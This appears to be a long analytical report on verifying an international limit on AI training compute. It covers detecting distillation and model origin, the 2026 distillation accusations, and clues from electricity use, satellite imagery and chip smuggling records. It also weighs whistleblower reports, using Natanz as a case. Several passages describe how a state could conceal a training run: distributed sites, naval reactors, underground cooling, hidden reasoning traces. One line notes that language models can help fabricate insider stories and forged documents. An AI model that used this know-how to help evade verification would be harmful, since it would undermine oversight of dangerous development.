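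The researchers tried this on more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents they named were correct, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the true cases. Using more prompts, they found more true cases but also more false ones, because independent models trained on similar data resemble each other. The results depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, fewer than 10 per cent of the parents they named in the more varied of two collections were correct. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, a thousandth of the number in the worked example's model, and the researchers did not test against developers who try to disguise a model's origin.

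Distillation leaves a fainter trace, because the student's weights never came from the teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, found that they could not reliably detect it from the student alone and needed an earlier version of the same model. They collected answers from several possible teachers and measured the probability that the student and the earlier version each assigned to every answer. If the probability had risen much more for one teacher's answers than for any other's, that teacher was the likely source.

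The method's accuracy depends heavily on whether the detection threshold was set using other students of the same teacher. When it was, the method gave the right answer in 26 of 28 trials on seven real models whose developers had openly distilled them from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The true teacher was missing from the list of candidates in half of the 28 trials. When the researchers tested 19 small models of their own, whose teachers had not been used to set the threshold, accuracy fell to 46 of 76. In 5 of the 19 cases where the true teacher was off the list, the method wrongly identified another model as the teacher.

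Two of their other findings are more of a problem for an analyst. When they hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, the method never identified it as the teacher. Some closed models, including OpenAI's o1, don't show customers their full reasoning. The trace also appeared after the student had trained on just 32 of the teacher's answers, so a positive test may show that a developer used another model's outputs without showing that those outputs contributed much.

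A company that owns a likely teacher can prepare by putting a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into everything the model writes. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports that, for models that had not learned from the watermarked teacher, the false alarm rate matched the rate the test was set to allow. This is very useful because an inspectorate could state the chance of a false alarm before looking at the suspect model. But only the teacher's owner can add the watermark, and Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that later training can often weaken or remove one.

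### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies issued an advisory that named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

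China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Four of the accused companies did not immediately reply to questions. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and often legitimate, but its complaint is about fraud and scale.

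The American companies' evidence comes largely from their own records of who sent which requests. Outsiders can't check these records, and the companies compete with the accused firms. The records may well prove that someone collected a great many answers, but they can't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from those answers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about the published counts of exchanges, the largest of which is Anthropic's figure of more than 151 million linked to Alibaba in three months.

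The counts settle little, as a rough calculation shows. If each of those exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens (an assumption), the total would be about 300 billion tokens. Training a fully active 4-trillion-parameter model on them once would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under a tenth of the limit in the invented agreement. Distillation can therefore take very little compute. But the developer also needs a base model to train on those answers, and building that model could have broken the limit, so proof of distillation clears a developer only if the base took little compute to build or came from somebody else.

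In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Mahmood (2026) tried to infer distillation's effect on Chinese AI progress from the models themselves. Chinese models have trailed American ones by a fairly steady few months. Mahmood argued that distillation would naturally produce this pattern and that independent innovation would be highly unlikely to. This is an informal likelihood ratio, and its flaw is that it compares distillation only with independent innovation. Developers who read the same published research but have fewer or older chips might also trail by a steady interval. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

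US officials have described the benefit in different ways. In an April memorandum, the White House said that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). That is slightly at odds with the phrase "critical core". A developer that did not distil rivals' models would be a useful comparison, and ByteDance may be one. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reported that ByteDance's founder forbade its researchers to do so and accepted slower progress as a result. If that is accurate, the gap between ByteDance and its Chinese competitors is some evidence of how much distillation helps, although the companies also differ in money, staff and chips.

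Tests on the models themselves have not settled the matter either. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, found signs that DeepSeek-R1 may have learned from OpenAI's o1. They call this finding preliminary, partly because the models R1 might have learned from may also have learned from one another.

### From an estimate to a likelihood ratio

An analyst could easily draw far too strong a conclusion from the model in the invented case by assuming that it was trained in the ordinary way, which is the point in dispute. Under that assumption, if the factor of three is a 90 per cent range and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is only about 1 chance in 3,500 that the true figure is below 10²⁶ FLOP.

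The likelihood ratio compares two other rates: how often a developer with an undeclared run would release a model that looks like this one, and how often a compliant developer would. Suppose the first rate is 30 per cent, since many violators would keep their best model private. Suppose the second is 5 per cent among compliant developers who do not distil, because some have better algorithms, some use a lot of computation for answers, and some have been wrongly estimated. The ratio is then 30 divided by 5, or 6, which is the value the invented case uses at first.

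That ratio leaves out compliant developers who distil on a large scale or build on a copied base. If they make up 20 in every 100, and 55 per cent of them end up with a model that looks this expensive, the count changes:

| Compliant developers | Out of 100 | Chance of such a model | Number with such a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large-scale distillation or copied base | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Large-scale distillation or copied base | 20 | 55% | 11 |
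| All | 100 | 15% | 15 |

Now 15 per cent of compliant developers would release such a model, so the ratio falls to 30 to 15, or 2, even though the model is the same and the estimate of 10²⁷ FLOP is just as reliable. For a developer already known to distil, the ratio is 30 to 55, or about 0.5, so the model would be slight evidence of compliance.

All these percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because few models have their true training on public record. The share of developers who distil matters most. An analyst would have trouble defending a share near zero after the accusations of 2026, so the later calculations use 2.

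A test of origin can change the ratio again. In experiments with an unfamiliar teacher, Rawat and colleagues detected 13 of 19 distilled students and made false accusations in 5 of 19 cases. If those rates held for the invented model, and for copied bases as well as distillation, a negative result would raise the ratio from 2 to about 3.4. A positive result would lower it to about 0.9, making the model almost worthless as evidence of an undeclared run. The invented analysts can't run this test because they have no earlier version of the model to compare it with, so their ratio stays at 2.

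Analysts should also ask which model was the teacher. Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. If the invented developer did that, the teacher might be the undeclared model, and evidence of distillation would point towards a violation. Analysts should therefore worry more if the teacher matches no public model than if it matches a well-known foreign one, which would support the innocent explanation.

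A developer that never releases its secret model, or anything made from it, leaves none of this evidence, so the absence of a suspicious model is only weak evidence of compliance. On the invented figures, 70 per cent of violators and 85 per cent of compliant developers would release no suspicious model, a ratio of about 0.8. The ratio would be even closer to 1 for a state that trains for its own military or intelligence services, because it has little reason to release the result.

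## What electricity, satellite images and chip trade records show

A developer that never releases its secret model still has to buy chips, put them in a building, power them and get rid of the heat. How much of this outsiders could notice depends mostly on the size of the training run.

### How big a secret run would be

At the efficiency assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The hypothetical developer's run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore need about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, and a run at the agreement's limit would need about 29,000 for the same period.

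An H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, allow 6 megawatts (MW) for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres gives overheads for non-Nvidia servers that would bring an H100 to nearly 1.5 kW. The invented case assumes 1.4 kW. At that rate, the run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 400 MW, and a run at the limit needs about 40 MW.

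A state can reduce these figures by training for longer. If it trains for three times as long, it needs a third of the chips and a third of the power. It can also buy newer chips, which do more work per watt. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, has 946 MW for its computers and computing capacity equal to 1.112 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. That is 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent, or about 1.1 kW with the average overhead at the sites Epoch AI covers. The figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ is for 16-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast.

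| Run | H100e needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days | 290,000 | 400 MW |
| 10²⁷ in 300 days | 96,000 | 135 MW |
| 10²⁷ in 100 days, chips as efficient as Colossus 2's | 290,000 | 320 MW |
| 10²⁷ in 100 days, 8-bit numbers | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 10²⁷ with all three changes | 48,000 | 53 MW |

The last row is troubling because a patient, well-equipped developer hiding its training could produce the same model with about an eighth of the power. The hypothetical case keeps the 400 MW figure, which fits a developer who wants to train quickly.

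Spreading the same computation over more days lowers the power a training run draws but not the total energy it uses. On H100s, 10²⁷ operations take about 970 gigawatt-hours whether the run lasts 100 days or 300. A year of meter readings can therefore reveal a slow run whose power use looks modest on any one day.

An analyst can also use the arithmetic to check whether a suspicious site is big enough for a particular training run. If the industrial site in the invented case drew 40 MW of unexplained power, a developer could have completed a run at the limit there in 100 days, but would have needed 1,000 days to train the released model. The power reading would still be evidence of an undeclared run, though probably not the one that produced the released model.

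The chips don't have to be in one place, either. Scher and Thiergart describe 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres, each drawing about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Even if the split made the run 30 per cent more expensive, they argue, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also warns that developers may arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring. With 5,000 H100s at each site, a run at the limit would need only six sites, and the invented model would need 58.

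### Electricity

The utility and the grid operator hold the best records of a site's power use, and in many countries the government controls both. Wasil and colleagues suggest that outsiders could obtain grid data by espionage or measure activity on the grid with their own devices. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments could share electricity data more readily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive. But a government hiding a training run could falsify the figures, so analysts need other evidence to compare them with.

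Substations and transmission lines can help analysts estimate a data centre's power supply because they are visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the example of Colossus, the AI company xAI's first large data centre in Memphis. The city's utility had published the locations and capacities of two substations there, one of 8 MW and one of 150 MW. A satellite image showed a third, about as large as the 150 MW one, which suggested another 150 MW. The utility's announcements confirmed that xAI had asked for that amount. A secretive country would not publish such figures, but analysts could compare its substations with similar ones elsewhere.

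A substation's size shows how much power a site could draw. Epoch AI reports that data centres typically average 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so a site built for 400 MW may use only 240 to 320 MW.

The larger an electrical load is, the fewer possible explanations it has. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers a site with 10,000 H100e, which draws about 10 MW around the clock. A utility would notice a customer that large, but an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw at least as much. That is probably an undercount because it leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. A 1 MW load could also come from a large hospital, hotel, supermarket, cold store or telephone exchange. None of these would draw 400 MW, but an aluminium smelter, a desalination plant or a data centre that does no training could.

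Power readings might eventually help to distinguish training from other computing. Baker and colleagues list this among their supplementary methods, but consider the measurements too coarse to be conclusive alone. Scher and Thiergart also expect the distinction to be difficult to make when a state is actively trying to deceive. For now, an unexplained load is evidence of some activity that uses electricity, which may not be computing.

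Someone hiding a training run can avoid the grid. Wasil and colleagues suggest putting the data centre inside a power plant, where the electricity never passes a customer's meter. Scher and Thiergart point to naval reactors, which each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts. The United States has at least 100 of them, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts this way, though not easily. They also cite a trend of chips' work per watt growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If that continued for five years, a run that now needs 400 MW would need about 40 MW.

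### Satellite images

Most large buildings look plain from above, so an analyst identifies a data centre mainly by what stands around it. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment (usually rectangular units with fans on top), backup generators lined up along the building, and a nearby substation. The data hall tends to be the largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

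Cooling equipment is the most useful of the three because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves as heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The analyst counts the units in the image and calculates:

Power for computers = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

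The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying the result by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or 1.4 for most others, gives the whole site's peak power. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. The capacity listed in a permit was almost exactly the same.

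Epoch AI believes that 80 per cent of its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, although the product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. That is accurate enough to tell a 400 MW site from a 40 MW one. The estimates depend on recognising the equipment, however. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon halls can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside.

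To estimate the number of chips from a site's power, an analyst has to know which chips are inside. Epoch AI usually infers this from data on who owns which chips, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. It now puts the whole Omaha site at 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of computer power, about two thirds of the chips that the invented model needs. An analyst who uses this method on a suspected site has already relied on chip trade records and shouldn't count them again as separate evidence.

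The Federation of American Scientists tested what satellite images add in two case studies of sites in its chosen range of at least 50 to 100 MW. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of a 100 MW data centre were complete. An image from 3 April shows that the foundations were still unfinished, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". At xAI's Colossus, the study identified the substations, the generators and two kinds of cooling. Epoch AI's estimates for the site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The study recounts how residents learned from photographs taken from an aeroplane that xAI had 35 gas turbines there, when the permits on offer were for 15. By October 2025, an image showed 12 turbines.

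Both cases show that images can expose a false declaration about a known site. A secret site must first be found, and the Federation of American Scientists concedes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding even the largest data centres, because the buildings can look too generic. Smaller ones may be inside existing offices or factories. The smallest run that would break the invented agreement needs only 40 MW, below the range of the case studies.

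Epoch AI found a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi after a newspaper report narrowed the search to one county. Its analysts looked for newly cleared land there and compared the buildings with a known Amazon site in Indiana. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. The database prioritises big sites and still consists mostly of American ones, so not all of the missing capacity is hidden. Still, the estimate shows how much a skilled team can document when most owners are not trying to hide their sites.

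In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, since it is hard to determine from them the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images can't show what is indoors, but says they can independently verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results suggest that images can give reasonable estimates of power consumption at large sites with visible cooling. Estimating the number and type of chips also requires ownership data, and no image shows what the chips are computing.

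Thermal images could help show whether a site is running. Wasil and colleagues call infrared particularly promising because chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging as a subject for future research. It notes that a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026 can resolve details of 3.5 metres, which would probably be enough to see useful signs at a data centre. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to judge when sites start operating, but a state under suspicion is unlikely to allow drone flights. This evidence does not show that a satellite could pick out a hidden data centre by its heat.

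How easily a state could hide the cooling may depend on the size of the site. Epoch AI argues in *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* that the huge chillers a large site needs are hard to conceal. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide the cooling fairly easily at smaller sites, with about 5,000 chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. But Baker and colleagues point out that only a few companies have experience building underwater data centres, so a government that hired one would involve more outsiders who might reveal the project.

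### Chip trade records

In principle, analysts do chip accounting by adding up the chips that a state imported or made, subtracting those it exported or scrapped, and comparing the remainder with the stock in its declared data centres. Any surplus could be in a hidden data centre.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres, partly because fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips. A search for data centres would also mostly find ones used for other work, since more than 80 per cent of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI when they wrote in 2024. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* adds that even a classified government programme has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which Wasil and colleagues describe,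 is a precedent for following goods after a sale. It checks buyers of American defence equipment before and after delivery.

Even honest states will often have a surplus of imported chips over declared ones. If a state imports 100,000 chips every three months and takes three months to install them, it will always have about 100,000 in warehouses and on lorries. Companies also resell chips abroad without anyone updating the records, and small firms buy a few hundred at a time for offices and laboratories that are too small to need declaring.

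Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI converts the gap of 50,000 chips to about 111,000 H100e. At the assumed efficiency, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days, or one of 10²⁷ in about 260. But the gap doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's range for the number that Megaspeed diverted to China starts at zero.

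Large-scale smuggling makes every national account of AI chips less reliable. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. It excludes computers that Chinese customers rent abroad.

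Part of the estimate comes from allegations in court cases and press investigations, which together cover almost 300,000 diverted H100e. Epoch AI lowered this figure because prosecutors have not proved most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raised the result to account for undiscovered smuggling. For the other part, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, relying partly on the same press reports. A separate estimate by the research group ChinaTalk was 452,000 H100e, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

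The least certain figure is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25 per cent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). Its text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60. Narrowing either range much would require finding more of the smuggling. If the known cases amounted to 150,000 H100e after discounting, a detection rate of 10 per cent would imply a total of 1.5 million, and a rate of 60 per cent would imply 250,000.

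New smuggling cases keep appearing. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, over 130 servers with some of the company's most advanced chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that this was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. If each server holds eight chips, the scheme involved about 1,000, far too few for a run at the limit. In October, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian company accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. At the prices in the largest case on Epoch AI's list, that would be around 17,000 H100e, more than half of what a 100-day run at the limit needs.

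How chips are smuggled matters to an analyst as much as how many are. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes alleged smuggling through seemingly legitimate companies, relabelled goods and transit points in Southeast Asia. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned firms in the United States leasing or selling advanced chips to companies in the same region. A single smuggled shipment can cause a false alarm in the transit country, whose records still show chips that have left, and a miss in the destination country, whose records never show them arriving. A training run can also leave no trace in customs data if the state makes its own chips or uses older ones.

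Better enforcement would reduce the amount of computing power that a state could hide, but might not reduce it enough. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario, written as a policy recommendation, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The group estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China began a competent effort a year before the deal and that the United States carried out the recommended policies well. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100e, which does not account for the chance of detecting the project once it was running. At the assumed efficiency, that many chips could complete the invented model's run in about 19 days.

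The number is so high because the group expects the world to have far more chips by then. Epoch AI's figures imply roughly 22 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025. The same percentages of that total would be 22,000 to 310,000 H100e. The low end is slightly less than a 100-day run at the limit needs, and the high end is slightly more than the invented model needs. The estimate depends on many judgements about future policy and has no track record. It also concerns *unambiguous* evidence. A diversion of that size might still leave several ambiguous signs, and combining indicators is useful only if it does.

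### Setting the three ratios

The likelihood ratios for the invented case are based on 100 imagined states that each carry out an undeclared run. Sixty use one or more hidden sites, and the other 40 train in declared data centres or on rented computers abroad. Those 40 would show an unexplained electricity load, suspicious cooling equipment or surplus chips only as often as compliant states do, because their undeclared runs create none of these signs.

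| Indicator | Violators with hidden sites who show it (of 60) | Other violators who show it (of 40) | All violators | Compliant states | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained electricity use | 26 | 4 | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Large cooling equipment | 18 | 2 | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| More chips than declared | 39 | 6 | 45% | 15% | 3 |

These percentages are invented, but there are reasons for their order. The earlier example of 100 states assumed an unexplained rise in electricity use in 60 per cent of cheating states and 10 per cent of the others. The 10 per cent is unchanged here, but the 60 is lowered to 30 because cheating states might generate their own power, split the training run between sites or need no new site.

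Cooling equipment gets the lowest rate among violators, because analysts have to know where to look. It still has the highest ratio, because few innocent sites without a declared data centre have rows of chillers large enough to cool one. A smelter might use as much power, but it would look different in satellite images. The ratio will fall as more countries build data centres to run finished models. If 10 per cent of compliant states had such a site, and hidden sites were no easier to spot, the ratio would drop to 2.2.

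A surplus of chips is the hardest sign of a hidden site to avoid, since training requires chips. But many compliant states also have a surplus because of resale, storage and smuggling, so it is no stronger evidence of undeclared training than the electricity indicator.

Finding nothing also lowers the odds of a violation, by more for some indicators than for others. On these figures, 55 per cent of violators and 85 per cent of compliant states have no surplus of chips, so chip accounts that balance multiply the odds by about 0.65. Images that show no suspicious cooling lower the odds less, multiplying them by 0.84, because most violators would also show none.

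Each ratio applies to its indicator alone. One innocent data centre at the industrial site could explain both the power load and the cooling equipment, so multiplying 3 by 4 would overstate the case. And if the rival explanation is a secret run inside a declared data centre, all three indicators have a ratio of 1. The people who work there are more likely to reveal such a run than anything visible from outside.

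## Weighing reports from whistleblowers and other insiders

An engineer on an undeclared training run may know what the chips are computing, the project's name, which building it is in and who decided not to report it. Power readings and satellite images can, at best, identify the building. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) gives leaders' intentions as an example of what only human sources can obtain. Intent matters because an inspectorate would probably treat a run left undeclared through clerical error differently from one concealed on a minister's order, and no instrument can distinguish the two.

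Baker and colleagues list who would know about a secret training run in a declared data centre: the researchers and engineers who work on it, the officials who ordered it and the staff who manage the computers. A hidden site adds builders, guards, suppliers, and finance and legal staff.

### Giving people a safe way to speak

A state could punish whistleblowers or block their messages. Encrypted messaging is little help to someone whose office has cameras and whose employer controls their computer. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that an agreement should require developers to send relevant staff on regular visits to a building that the inspectorate secures. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a person with something to report would not stand out.

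An engineer can know all about a training run without knowing whether the state declared it. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees privately check the parts of a declaration that concern their own work. Inspectors could also interview staff, who might reveal a violation by contradicting one another.

Money may also encourage insiders to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a case against the bank Merrill Lynch in which three whistleblowers shared $83 million. Rewards that large also tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only after independent confirmation. They also suggest offering asylum, which may matter more than money to someone whose own government is hiding the training run.

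Legal protection for AI workers was patchy in 2026. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill, was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2025, updated 2026). It would let workers take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Those who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and twice their lost pay. The Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that the restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements AI companies allegedly use deter staff from approaching the government. A 2025 California law protects certain safety staff at developers of the largest models, and the European Union's AI Act extends an older whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

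These measures cover reports about companies made to domestic authorities. None of them clearly protects an employee who tells an international inspectorate about a government's secret project.

### What the exiles said about Natanz

On 14 August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a press conference in Washington about two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The group's spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, placed the Natanz site on an old highway 40 kilometres south-east of Kashan (Jafarzadeh 2002, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*). He named two construction companies, said the cover story was a desert-control project, and gave the Tehran street address of a front company called Kala-Electric.

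Governments already knew a good deal before the exiles' press conference. According to Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, the United States had reportedly briefed the IAEA nearly three months earlier, and several states had passed on suspicions since the early 1990s. Jeffrey Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), cites press reports that American analysts had been studying images and purchasing records for about a year. Lewis believes that someone leaked their findings to the exiles, in which case the briefing and the press conference came from the same source. The dates remain unclear, because in a board record, IAEA (2003), the agency's head says that the information reached its staff only in September 2002.

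The IAEA asked Iran about the sites that month. Iran agreed to an October visit, but it did not take place until February 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) describes two uranium enrichment plants at Natanz. The smaller plant already had more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in place, and Iran intended to put over 50,000 centrifuges in the larger. Iran also confirmed that it was building a heavy water plant at Arak.

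The company name was also useful. Iran admitted that the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran had made centrifuge parts, but at first refused to let inspectors take samples there. According to a second IAEA report of the same title, from August 2003, Iranian officials later said that the company had also assembled and tested centrifuges. By the time inspectors took samples that month, Iran had considerably altered the premises, and the agency warned that this could affect the results. Publicity had given Iran a year's notice. An AI developer could remove evidence with much less notice, since it could delete its training logs in an afternoon.

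The exiles seem to have been wrong about the purpose of Natanz. They gave none in their published statement, but Lewis writes that they called the site a fuel production plant. In December 2002, analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, publicly identified it as a probable centrifuge plant, using satellite photographs.

The failures the IAEA listed in June 2003 mostly concerned uranium that Iran had imported in 1991 and then processed without reporting it. Construction at Natanz was not among them. Until February 2003, Iran had to supply design information for a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Similarly, an insider can be right about a secret data centre before anyone has broken a limit on training.

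### The group's other claims

In 2003 the exiles named two more sites, near the town of Hashtgerd. Inspectors who went there in August found that one mainly did agricultural research. The other was a laser laboratory where they saw no enrichment work, although Iranian officials said they had moved some equipment out. Later that year, Iran admitted carrying out laser enrichment experiments there. Anyone who had scored the claim as false in August would have had to change the score.

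The group's claim from February 2015 fared worse. The group alleged that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 at "Lavizan-3", a site deep under a Tehran suburb (The Washington Times, 2015). Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, checked satellite images and found no substation or high-voltage line to power the enrichment machines. Winter images showed no patches of melted snow above ventilation shafts. More than a dozen images taken over ten years showed no vehicles on the grounds, and the earth above the supposed halls had been undisturbed since 2004. The group had also emphasized a lead-lined door, but the lead would be pointless because a few sheets of paper stop the alpha radiation that uranium emits. The site made passports and identity cards, according to Lewis in *Applying New Tools to Nonproliferation*.

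Nobody can calculate a reliable success rate from this record. The Iran Policy Committee's *Press Conference with Patrick Clawson, Alireza Jafarzadeh, Paul Leventhal, and Raymond Tanter* (2005) refers to many allegations that inspectors had not pursued.

### Checking a report

Analysts should first ask whether the person could have seen what the report describes. A cooling technician at a hidden site may know its power load to the megawatt but not whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. It also helps to separate what the person saw from what colleagues said and what the person inferred. When a report comes through an organisation, analysts should ask the same question about the organisation's sources. The exiles attributed a later claim to 50 sources inside the Iranian government, according to The Iran Primer's *Secret Nuclear Facility*, but analysts can't question those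 sources because they are anonymous.

A source's motive is less useful for judging whether a report is true than people tend to think. The exiles wanted to bring down the Iranian government, but they were right that Natanz was a secret nuclear site. Mulligan, who served in the CIA, lists reasons why established agents fabricate, including money, fear of dismissal and the loss of their access to secrets. Many people in AI have mixed feelings about their work, which could make them more willing to speak honestly, or to exaggerate a danger they sincerely believe in. A bad motive should raise the analyst's estimate of how often such a person would invent a story, but it doesn't show that this particular story is invented.

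Detail is valuable only if someone can check it. An address or a delivery date is more useful than pages of background description because it can be proved wrong. The Iraqi source "Curveball" described in detail weapons laboratories that did not exist. Mulligan warns that a fabricator can now give a language model the names, job titles and structure of a real organisation and get back a plausible story, with matching forged documents and photographs.

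The account should also be internally consistent, and its numbers should be possible. Someone who claims that 5,000 H100s trained the invented model over one summer has some part of the claim wrong, since the job would take those chips almost 16 years. An honest source's account will normally vary a little between interviews, so an analyst should ask about small discrepancies before treating them as lies.

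Finally, analysts need to compare the report with everything that was already public. If all its correct details had appeared in newspapers or on satellite maps, the supposed insider may have learned them there. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying, because a person who repeats a journalist's wrong count of buildings probably got it from the journalist.

### Grading the source and the content

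Many intelligence services record the outcome of such checks in the Admiralty system, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. The analyst grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if its reliability can't be judged. The analyst then grades the content from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if its truth can't be judged. An implausible report from a trusted agent might get A5. A first-time whistleblower would normally get F even if the report is plausible.

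Grading a source and its report separately is meant to stop the source's reputation from deciding whether analysts judge the report true. But analysts mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, according to earlier research that Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) review. They also interpret the grades inconsistently. In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975), US army captains chose which of two camps was more likely to come under attack, given reports with different grades. They also separately put a probability on each grade. In a third of cases, a captain's two answers conflicted or did not clearly agree.

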